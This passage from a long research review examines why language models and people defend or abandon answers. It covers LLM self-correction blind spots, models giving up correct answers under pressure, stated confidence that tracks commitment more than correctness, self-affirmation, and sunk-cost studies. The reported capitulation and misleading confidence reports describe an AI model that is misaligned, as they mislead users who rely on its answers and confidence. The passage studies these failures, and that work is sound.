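Subtracting this direction while the model processed its own error should make its internal state more like the one for a user's error. The models then corrected themselves more often, and the effect grew with the amount subtracted. Subtracting a random direction of the same size generally had little effect, as did adding the original direction. A direction calculated from the school mathematics problems also worked on the other two sets, except that Qwen's blind spot on the trivial questions was too small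 (18%) to show a clear difference.

Too strong a push did harm, and at the highest setting Llama's score on the trivial questions fell from 49% to 27%. Llama also occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user.

Tsui suggests that the blind spot comes from post-training, because people who write or rate example replies prefer polished ones. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several collections of post-training examples. In five standard collections, the typical example contained none, and an example at the 95th percentile contained one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

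Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, going through them twice. This reduced the average blind spot by 76.0%.

| Questions | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Correct after training, error in user's message | Correct after training, error in model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% | 55.6% | 36.3% |
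| Real errors in solutions | 88.9% | 21.2% | 29.5% | 23.2% |

More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking rather than more mathematics. But it still failed on most of the harder problems, whether the error was its own or a user's. A small blind spot means only that the model corrects its own errors about as well as it corrects a user's.

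Tsui calls this causal evidence that the composition of the training data produces the blind spot. It shows that such examples can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show that a lack of them caused it. Qwen3 also complicates the explanation. Its developers trained it to reason, and the same network can run with its "thinking" mode on or off. The blind spot reappears when the mode is off, so learning to correct errors in one format doesn't guarantee that a model will do so in another.

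An even simpler remedy is to add "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average and more than doubled the share of correct answers. Adding "But" or "However" helped less. The table shows the share of correct final answers after an error in the model's own reply, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model without reasoning | On its own | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
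|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding "Wait" barely changed the model's internal activity along the role direction, so the word seems to work in another way. Tsui suspects that models learned during pretraining that such words tend to come before reconsideration.

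Every reply in this test contained an error, so the test doesn't show what the word does after a correct answer. The word might then prompt the model to find fault where there is none, and chatbot users usually don't know whether an answer is correct. A second look may also change nothing, as in *TuringSpace*, where models often questioned a false belief about a CAPTCHA but rarely gave it up.

**Errors the models made themselves.** The 64.5% figure is for errors that Tsui inserted into the model's answers. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the model that had made it as though a user had written it. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

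This figure is not directly comparable with the 64.5%, because the blind spot concerns errors that a model can recover from when a user makes them, while a model's natural errors include many that it can't recognise. Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum, because it counts only the errors that a model demonstrably had the knowledge to catch. It is still far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues reported for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their checks were easier because they isolated the false claim and asked a direct question about it, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677. Relabelling alone would therefore catch only a small part of the errors a model makes in ordinary use, and finding the claim to question may matter more.

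In Tsui's test, models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or, in some cases, a negative one, meaning they recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from a user's. The blind spot is therefore mainly a problem for models, or modes, that answer immediately.

### When the objection seems to be the model's own

Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon an answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) first told a model to write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument for the wrong option and asked again. Half of the challenges gave no source. The other half added a note that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, when asked the same question.

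They tested seven models on questions drawn from a sample of 2,052, with reasoning modes turned off. The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer.

| Model | Argument with no source | Argument credited to the model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
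| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The note increased the rate in all seven models. A drive to defend the first answer doesn't easily explain this, because the note should have left that drive unchanged or strengthened it. The result fits better with the idea that a model gives extra weight to any text it takes to be its own. In this experiment, the model's correct answer and the argument against it both seemed to be its own work.

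Giving the earlier answer some extra weight would be reasonable, since someone who learns that they answered the same question differently on another day has a reason to doubt both answers. But the note was misleading because it left out that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for the wrong option.

The effect of ownership was small compared with the effects of topic and model. Models abandoned their answers in 80.8% of challenges on moral disputes but only 20.9% on elementary mathematics, where arguments are easier to check. When Nikeghbal and colleagues also swapped arguments between models, which model was challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in how often models gave way, and which model wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%.

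A model's refusal to argue for a wrong answer was a poor predictor of whether it would resist such an argument. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.3% of the requests to argue for a wrong option, more than any other model, and was also the easiest to talk out of a correct answer. The experiment started only from correct answers, so it can't show whether telling a model that an objection is its own would also help it abandon a wrong answer. If it does, the same note could reduce doubling down but also lead models to give up correct answers.

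### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

People often ask a chatbot how sure it is before deciding whether to believe it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether the reply is informative. Eight models answered questions and, in a separate step, rated their confidence. They then saw their answer again and had to either commit to it, which would supposedly show it to a user, or say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they gave their ratings.

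A useful rating should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. The same measure shows how well the ratings separate the answers a model later commits to from those it withholds. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the ratings scored 16 points higher at predicting whether the model would commit than at predicting whether it was right.

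For the four models that don't reason first, Kumaran compared these stated ratings with the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, scoring 62% to 80% against 51% to 68%. They also predicted commitment about as well as they predicted correctness.

The 16-point difference might arise because a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Its ratings would then predict the decision very well even if they measured only the chance of being right. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of each stated rating that the answer probabilities could account for. For ratings on a verbal scale, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 64%, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 49%. The ratings therefore contained something related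 to standing by an answer but not to its being right.

Similarly, activity inside Gemma 4 31B immediately after it answered, before any mention of withholding, predicted whether it would later commit to the answer. A simple classifier trained on this activity scored about 94% at predicting commitment and about 66% at predicting whether the answer was correct. Pushing the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers, so the link between internal activity and withholding is at least partly causal.

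The evidence is less clear for the four models that reason before answering. Their ratings also predicted commitment better than correctness, but answer probabilities are a poor baseline for these models because their uncertainty is spread over many reasoning steps. In four of the seven cases where both measures were available, the stated rating predicted correctness better than the answer probability did.

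When a chatbot repeats a doubtful claim and says it is "95% sure", that reply is better evidence that it will repeat the claim again than that the claim is true. A user can instead start a new conversation, which removes the earlier answer from the context window, and ask about one checkable detail, as Zhang and colleagues did with the factors of 9677.

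## Threats to self-image and saving face

A language model gives extra weight to an answer labelled as its own, which it could do without minding being wrong. People do mind being wrong. For example, when a fingerprint examiner admits to a misreading, the admission threatens their own sense of being competent and careful, and it may also make colleagues and courts trust them less.

These two explanations for denying error make different predictions. If people deny errors to protect their self-image, they should do so even when nobody else will know, and should do so less when they have some other reason to think well of themselves. If they deny errors to save face, denial should depend on who is watching and should be rarer when they have a respectable way to back down. Most real errors, including the one in the Mayfield case, threaten both self-image and face.

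### Protecting self-image

Claude Steele set out self-affirmation theory, the best-known version of the private explanation, in 1988. In this theory, people try to maintain a general sense of being good and capable, which has many sources. They can therefore respond to a threat in one area by defending themselves there or by recalling their strengths elsewhere. Conceding a point about murder rates is less threatening to a death penalty supporter who has just been thinking about being a good friend.

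In 1983, Steele and Thomas Liu found that people who wrote an essay against their own opinion didn't shift towards the essay's position if, straight afterwards, they could affirm an unrelated value that mattered to them. Dissonance theory in its simplest form doesn't predict this, since affirming the value doesn't remove the inconsistency between the essay and their opinion. But the result depends on the induced-compliance method, which produced far smaller effects when 39 laboratories tested it than in the early studies.

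Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, applied the theory to unwelcome evidence. They recruited students with strong views for or against capital punishment and told them the study was about memory. Half wrote about a time when a trait they prized, such as a sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. All then read a four-page scientific report, invented by the researchers, that contradicted their view. Opponents of the death penalty read that murder rates had fallen in 12 of 14 states that adopted it, and supporters read that they had risen.

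Among the 72 students whose answers counted, those who had affirmed themselves responded more favourably to the report on a combined measure, which included how reasonable and well informed they thought its writers were. But their attitudes to capital punishment moved about as much as the other students' did, by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale compared with 1.56.

The researchers used a stronger affirmation in the second experiment. Eighty students took a test of how well they could read people in photographs. The experimenter told about half of them that they had got 22 of the 25 questions right, asked in apparent disbelief whether they had taken the test before, and invited them to explain their talent. The rest heard nothing about their scores. After reading the hostile report, the praised students moved 1.93 points towards it on a seven-point scale, and the others moved 1.25. Of the praised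 students, 61.9% moved at least two points, compared with 39.5% of the others.

Those percentages correspond to 26 of 42 students and 15 of 38. If one fewer of the praised students had moved that far, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

A third experiment, in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights judged a debate, is some evidence that praise does not just make people agreeable. Affirmed participants were more critical of the debater on their own side and less confident in their own view, whereas people who were merely agreeable would have been kinder to both debaters. Still, the capital punishment reports were fictitious and one-sided, so being more persuaded by them shows less resistance but not necessarily better judgement.

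### The replication record

Geoffrey Cohen and David Sherman's review *The Psychology of Change* (2014) helped make self-affirmation a standard remedy for defensiveness. Later findings have been mixed, and the evidence is weakest in politics, where Cohen and colleagues began their work.

Lyons, Farhart and colleagues list 13 earlier political experiments, with 35 to 509 participants each, in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*. Nearly all the main results were statistically significant, but often only just. Three experiments published together in 2015 had p-values of 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043. A real effect tested on enough people would usually produce much smaller values, so several values this close to 0.05 suggest that less favourable results went unpublished.

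In 2018 they asked other researchers for unpublished studies, whatever the findings, and included every one they were offered. The 11 studies, by eight teams, had about 8,300 participants in all and covered topics including climate change, immigration and conspiracy theories. According to the theory, affirmation should help only people whose identity is under threat, so the researchers measured how much more it changed those people's answers than everyone else's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled difference was −0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083. They found no sign of the predicted effect, though a modest one remains possible.

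A call for unpublished studies will tend to attract failures, much as journals tend to select successes. Five of the 11 studies gave participants no new information to resist, so they are only loosely related to the experiment on capital punishment. The other six did give them new information but were no more successful. None of the 11 exactly repeated an earlier study.

Self-affirmation has a better record in health research. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2014) pooled 144 tests in which people affirmed themselves and read about a health risk. Affirmation made people slightly more willing to accept the message (d = 0.17, from 34 tests), raised their intention to change by a similar amount (d = 0.14), and had a larger effect on their behaviour (d = 0.32). If affirmation works by making a warning easier to accept, its effect on acceptance should be at least as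 large as its effect on behaviour, but it was smaller. The 34 tests of acceptance had about 100 participants each. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.17 takes about 540 people per group, so single experiments of this size provide very little evidence.

So affirmation may help people a little to accept an unwelcome fact about their own health, but it probably helps much less with unwelcome political facts. The private explanation could still be right, since people could be defending their self-image in political arguments even if a few minutes of writing about friendship is too weak to stop them.

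### Keeping the respect of others

Refusing to apologise can make people feel better about themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *People Who Never Apologize Are Probably Happier Than You* describes a study by Okimoto, Wenzel and Hedrick, *Refusing to apologize can have psychological benefits* (2013), in which participants recalled offences they had committed, ranging from cutting someone off on the road to stealing. They then wrote an email that either apologised or refused to, and those who refused reported higher self-esteem.

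Okimoto and colleagues measured a private benefit of refusing to apologize, even though a refusal is addressed to someone else. Their result therefore fits the self-image explanation as well as the face-saving one. It also complicates self-affirmation theory's advice, since refusing to back down may itself make people feel better about themselves. The researchers measured the benefit immediately, and a person who feels stronger after writing an email of refusal may regret it when the other person replies.

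The public explanation depends on whether other people penalise those who change course. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 Americans judged a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive spent the remaining money to finish the inferior product, and others read that the executive abandoned it to limit the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who finished the product higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35), but the difference in ability ratings was smaller and not statistically significant. They also found the executive who finished it funnier, although the story did not mention humour, so part of the effect may be a general good impression.

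In the second experiment, each of 602 participants received a bonus and could send any share of it to a stranger who had supposedly faced the executive's decision. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the stranger could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to a stranger who had kept to the original course of action and 47% to one who had not.

A third experiment tested whether this trust was deserved. Its 1,589 participants made the executive's decision themselves and then chose how much of the tripled money to return. Those who had stayed the course returned 35% of it, and the others returned 31%. Half the participants believed that the person sending the money would see their decision, and half believed that nobody would. Both groups were equally likely to stay the course.

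That last result doesn't fit the public explanation well. Persisting earns trust, but people didn't persist more often when they could earn trust by doing so. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalised how others would judge them and so behave as if watched. It's also possible that people persist for other reasons, even though it does earn them trust.

In a dissertation, Dorison's co-author Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who invested more in a project after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment. Observers seem to reward loyalty to a past decision rather than spending in general.

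Leaders can avoid the penalty for changing course by announcing in advance what would change their mind. In a 2024 study by Ariella Kristal and Charles Dorison, described by Georgetown University, leaders who publicly pledged to change course under a specified condition could do so and keep people's trust. The FBI laboratory could have pledged, before it knew the result of the Spanish comparison, to withdraw the identification pending a new examination if the result was negative.

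### What could play these parts in a model

Three products of a chatbot's training could make it act as though it had a self-image or a reputation to protect, even though it has no career and usually keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends.

Companies train their assistants on examples of how a character talks. If the character describes itself as an expert who is seldom wrong, the model might defend its answers as that character would.

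Another possible explanation is the preferences of the people who rate the model's replies. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors raters noticed, and offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. This resembles the reward that Dorison and colleagues observed, since in both cases an audience gives credit for sounding sure. It would also explain a model behaving the same way with nobody present, because the raters influenced it during training.

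However, the same ratings can reward agreeing with the user. Together, the two preferences predict a model that sounds certain until someone objects, then gives in rather than doubling down.

The last possible explanation is imitation. A model is trained on a vast number of arguments in which nobody backs down, and it may continue a dispute the way disputes usually go. There is fairly good evidence that models learn whole patterns of behaviour from text, such as GPT-4o's resemblance to the textbook account of free choice. But human text also contains corrections, apologies and retractions, so the existence of defensive writing doesn't explain when a model will reproduce it and when it will apologise instead.

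Of the three, researchers have tested the effect of a self-description most directly.

### Training models on reactions to a late bus

In Aaron Beck's theory of depression, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to events, what they notice, how they explain setbacks, and whether they try at all. Someone who believes they are incapable will see a missed bus as one more thing they couldn't manage. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model only on such reactions would also give it the underlying beliefs and the other tendencies that follow from them.

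The researchers used six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday situations from that belief's point of view. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then trained ten open-weight models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. During training, the system prompt told the model it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

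The researchers tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, which had 96 situations and six replies to each, one for each belief. They counted the reply a model gave the highest probability as its choice. On the parts of the questionnaire that the training examples didn't cover, such as how a person explains an event or copes with it, the trained belief's share of the choices rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations did not produce this shift. General gloom or cheerfulness doesn't fully explain it either, because among the replies with the same tone as the trained belief, the models chose the one expressing that belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

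The size of the shift also depended on whose reactions the sentences were presented as. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Text in the model's own conversational role also had the most influence in the experiments on earlier answers.

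Wu and colleagues then tested behaviour in three of the ten models. They gave each model 817 factual multiple-choice questions, with and without the extra option "I don't know". To rule out differences in knowledge, they looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version answered correctly without that option. The "incapable" versions gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" versions did. The phrase appeared in only four of their 343 training reactions.

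In other tests, the researchers told the models that their answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, or pushed back on an answer. The table compares the two versions of each model. The figures for Llama are averages over three training runs.

| Model | "I don't know", trained as incapable | "I don't know", trained as capable | Extra probability of stopping after being told it was wrong, incapable v. capable (points) | Extra changes of answer after pushback, incapable v. capable (points) |
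|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.6% | 3.7% | +13.0 | +31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | +9.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | +11.7 | −0.2 |

All these comparisons are between two trained versions of a model, so they don't show how much of each gap comes from the "incapable" training making the model hesitant and how much from the "capable" training making it bold.

Saying "I don't know" was tied fairly closely to beliefs about competence, and stopping less so. In Llama and Gemma, training on "worthless" reactions increased stopping almost as much as training on "incapable" ones, so a negative self-description in general may be enough to increase it.

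The mathematics test also gave models no way to defend an answer, since they could only stop or try again, and either choice meant accepting that the answer was wrong. The results in the last column come closer to measuring doubling down, but they differ between models. In Llama, the "incapable" version was much more likely to change its answer when challenged, by 11 to 47 points depending on the training run. In the other two models, training made no difference. Even in Llama, changing answers more often could mean better revision or more capitulation, depending on whether the first answers were right.

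### Why this is not evidence of felt threat

Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. Several of their findings are evidence against interpreting these results as a model losing its self-confidence.

The pattern did not depend much on the situation, whereas people feel threatened by particular events, such as failing at something they care about. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral request to "say something", the shift in Llama fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. The model had mostly learned to talk in a certain way whatever had happened.

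Training also shifted the models' judgements about Sam, and about someone called Jordan who had never appeared in the training text, roughly as much as it shifted their judgements about themselves. A person whose self-worth has been hurt doesn't normally conclude that a stranger is incapable too.

A prompt could often produce the same behaviour without any training. Wu and colleagues described the belief to four models in the system prompt and tested four behaviours, including saying "I don't know" and stopping. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour, at least one version of the prompt reproduced the effect. A character described in one sentence can't have been worn down by experience, so the simplest explanation is that the models had already learned how such a character tends to act and imitated it. This supports the imitation account, although these characters were defeated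 rather than defensive.

The tests also measured the probabilities that the models gave to prepared replies. The models didn't write their own answers, so there were no protests, excuses or apologies to interpret.

Finally, self-affirmation theory is about people who think well of themselves and meet evidence against that opinion, but the experiment deals with a low opinion of oneself. Wu and colleagues did not test how their models respond to contrary evidence over a long conversation. Testing the effect of a threat to self-image would need a model that has taken a position, evidence that the position is wrong, and some variation in what being wrong would mean for the model.

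### Written guidance on mistakes

Developers now write down the self-description they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. It also says that Claude's sense of security should not depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes.

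According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic says it cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being" partly for Claude's own sake and partly because these may affect its judgement and safety. The company also says it doesn't know whether Claude is conscious in any way. The concern about judgement and safety applies whether or not Claude feels anything, because a self-description can change what a model does, as the late-bus experiment showed.

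The reasoning is close to Steele's, in that an assistant whose worth doesn't rest on being right has less to defend when it is wrong. But outside health, there is only limited evidence that security makes people more open-minded. For models, the constitution describes what Anthropic wants and can't show that Claude behaves accordingly.

The details of such a description could matter a good deal, because telling a model that it is capable may have the opposite effect from telling it that mistakes don't diminish it. The "capable" version of Llama was less likely than the "incapable" one to change its answer after pushback, which would help if the answer was right but hurt if it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues drew a similar distinction for people. Earlier researchers had found that high self-esteem makes people harder to persuade, but Cohen and colleagues argued that affirmation works differently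 because it reminds people that their worth doesn't rest only on the disputed opinion.

Of these experiments, Wu and colleagues' prompt conditions come closest to testing reassurance. The four models were 21 to 34 points more likely to give up on hard problems when told in one sentence that they were incapable than when told they were capable. But they weren't told that an error would be forgiven or punished, so the experiment tested the effect of describing their ability, not of threatening them.

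An experiment closer to the human ones would put the same wrong answer in a model's earlier reply, present the same decisive evidence against it, and vary only a preceding passage. In one version, the model would write about something it does well that is unrelated to the question. In a second, it would read that errors are expected and easily corrected, and in a third, that a single error will lead to its replacement. A control passage of the same length, like the students' list of meals, would show how much any extra text changes the answer. Half the trials should start with a correct answer and a bad objection, because a passage that makes the model change its answer in both cases has only made it more compliant.

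## Escalation of commitment in people

People who defend a mistaken investment may keep putting money into it, whereas defending a mistaken opinion mostly risks embarrassment. The original explanation for this escalation of commitment was close to dissonance theory. It held that people dislike thinking they chose badly, so they invest more to show that they didn't.

### Ten million dollars, then twenty

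Barry Staw tested this idea in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois a case study about a company with falling earnings and 10 million dollars to invest in either its consumer division or its industrial division. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that a different financial officer had chosen it. All the students then saw figures for the next five years. For some, the chosen division returned to profit while the other kept declining, and for the rest the results were reversed. The students then divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions, and Staw recorded how much went to the one that had received the first investment.

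If people escalate to justify themselves, the students who had picked a division that then did badly should have invested the most in it, because only they had a mistake of their own to defend. Staw found that they did. The table compares his averages, in millions of dollars, with those from *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), which used the same materials with 400 Americans recruited online.

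| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | Staw, 1976 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, badly | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| The participant, well | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Another officer, badly | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Another officer, well | 8.4 | 9.0 |

In the replication, people again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves (d = 0.41). But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, and people whose chosen division had done badly gave it less than half of the new money. The effect of having made the choice was not reliably larger after bad results than after good ones.

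Dhanda and colleagues still see some support for self-justification in the effect of responsibility. This is hard to accept, because responsibility added 2.5 million dollars after good results and only 1.4 million after bad ones, and someone whose choice has paid off has nothing to justify. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2009. People who choose the consumer division probably have some reason to prefer it, and they may still have that reason five years later. Those who inherit someone else's choice will often have preferred the other division. The free-choice experiments on dissonance had a similar flaw, because a choice can reveal a preference without changing it.

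A Polish replication by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers in Economics and Business Review (2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 people, who gave more to the division that was doing better. It left out one step of Staw's procedure, in which the responsible students briefly justified their first choice in writing. The firefighter students held on to a belief more firmly after explaining it, so the writing may have contributed to Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which people's own choice fails and also found no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funding, and the rest split the money about evenly.

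### Theatre tickets and an invisible plane

Staw varied who made the decision, while Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked whether past spending matters in itself. In their field experiment, they randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought a season ticket for the Ohio University Theater to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. They colour-coded the tickets and counted the stubs after each play, leaving out six people who had bought tickets as couples.

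Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while those who got a $2 discount used 3.32 and those who got a $7 discount used 3.29. They all had the same plays ahead of them, so the price they had paid should not have mattered. The evidence is fairly weak. Each difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and there was no reliable difference over the last five plays. Oddly, saving $2 also reduced attendance about as much as saving $7, perhaps because people value a play less if they got any discount on it.

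In their best-known question, an airline is building a plane that radar can't detect, and a competitor has just begun selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. Should the airline go ahead with its own? The table shows the answers to five versions of the question.

| Version | Said yes |
|---|---|
| You are the president, and a 10-million-dollar project is 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are the president, and the project would cost 1 million but hasn't begun | 10 of 60 (17%) |
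| You are the president, and the project would cost 10 million but hasn't begun | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme Airlines has a 10-million-dollar project that is 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme Airlines could begin a 1-million-dollar project | 2 of 37 (5%) |

People who read that the project was nearly finished also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41% on average compared with 34%. Past spending may therefore affect people's beliefs as well as their actions, although Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism came before or after the decision to continue.

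These answers don't isolate the effect of sunk costs. In the unfinished project, 1 million dollars completes a 10-million-dollar plane. In the other versions, 1 million buys a 1-million-dollar plane or 10 million buys a 10-million-dollar plane. Nobody without a sunk cost was offered a 10-million-dollar plane for 1 million, so some of those who agreed to finish the project may have been thinking only about the future.

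Another of their questions has a different problem, as it may not separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of price. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when the trips were free prizes from a radio station, 44 of 86 students chose the more expensive one. The price seems to have influenced them even though they had paid nothing, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality.

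### The size of the effect

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 results on how money already spent affects decisions. The average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. It was 0.58 for using something already paid for and 0.44 for continuing a project, but the difference was not reliable. Older people were less susceptible than younger ones. For things already paid for, the effect weakened with time, as it did in the theatre study. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and many experiments on projects mixed sunk costs with other influences.

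Reviews of published studies may also overstate an effect, as two reviews of induced compliance apparently did before 39 laboratories tested it. Experiments on real behaviour give less consistent results than questionnaires. Roth and colleagues describe a field experiment in Zambia in which the price households paid for a water purifier had no detectable influence on how much they used it. In a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which larger past investments made people more likely to continue in hypothetical scenarios, but made the same people less likely to continue in a task with real decisions. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier sunk-cost effect for mental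 effort.

Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Their review also suggests that the causes of escalation include protecting one's image, having different interests from one's employer and lacking better options.

### Competing causes

Most proposed explanations of escalation predict that someone who has spent a lot will spend more, so researchers have to look for conditions under which the predictions differ.

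| Proposed cause | People should escalate more when |
|---|---|
| Self-justification | they made the failing choice themselves |
| Dislike of waste | stopping would leave something unused |
| Hope of recovering a loss | they have already lost a lot, whoever chose |
| Closeness to completion | little remains to be done, whatever it has cost |
| Fear of regret | they would find out what they missed by stopping |
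| Reputation | other people can see their decision |

**Self-justification.** One problem for this explanation is the replications of Staw's experiment, and another is that people also persist because of what someone else has invested. Christopher Olivola called this the interpersonal sunk-cost effect in 2018, and found that people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake when another person had put time, effort and money into it. They had made no mistake to justify. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports the same pattern in a task with real decisions, where people persisted more after a partner had invested effort. They may have been showing consideration for the partner, which is not obviously irrational. But self-justification could still be an additional cause when people make the original decision themselves, and in the airline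 question people were more willing to continue as president than as outside judges of Acme.

Arkes and Blumer's preferred explanation was that people dislike waste. They asked people to imagine buying two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, to share with a friend who then cancels. Both dinners are already cooked, and one must be thrown away. Most people had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one, even though they had no failing project to rescue or defend. In another scenario, a bankrupt competitor offers the owner of a printing company a better press for $10,000. If the owner had just bought new trucks, 77% of people would buy the press, but only 53% would if the owner had just bought a different press. Here, the dislike of waste led some people to turn down a good purchase rather than continue a bad one.

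Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, replicated two of three later studies by Arkes on waste. In one of the two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their decision. However, waste can't be the only cause, because the experiments with a partner's effort also found that people who had put in effort themselves persisted when stopping wasted nothing.

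**Recovering a loss.** Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler used it to explain why someone who has bought a ticket will go to a football game in a blizzard while a friend with a free ticket stays at home. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of losing x dollars is √x, that the ticket cost $9, and that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $16. Suppose also that the game is worth 4 units of pleasure, exactly enough to make up for the snow (√16 = 4). The friend with the free ticket doesn't care either way. For the person who paid:

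going = 4 − √(16 + 9) = 4 − 5 = −1

staying at home = −√9 = −3

Going is better because the snow adds only 2 units of pain to a loss the person already feels, instead of 4. The theory doesn't require the ticket holder to have made a mistake or to care what others think. It also predicts that people who are losing will take long shots. Arkes and Blumer cite an old finding that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many gamblers are behind.

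**Closeness to completion.** A project with more money in it is usually nearer the end. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993, people responded mainly to how much of the project was complete and little to the amount spent. People may also dislike undoing progress. *Doubling-back aversion* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which many people kept to a longer route instead of turning back to take a quicker one, although they had not misjudged how long each would take.

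**Regret.** Dhanda and colleagues also repeated an experiment about a $10 bet on whether a bus will arrive soon. In the original, people were more willing to continue the bet if they had made it themselves and if they would learn the outcome even after withdrawing. The replication, with 568 participants, found neither effect.

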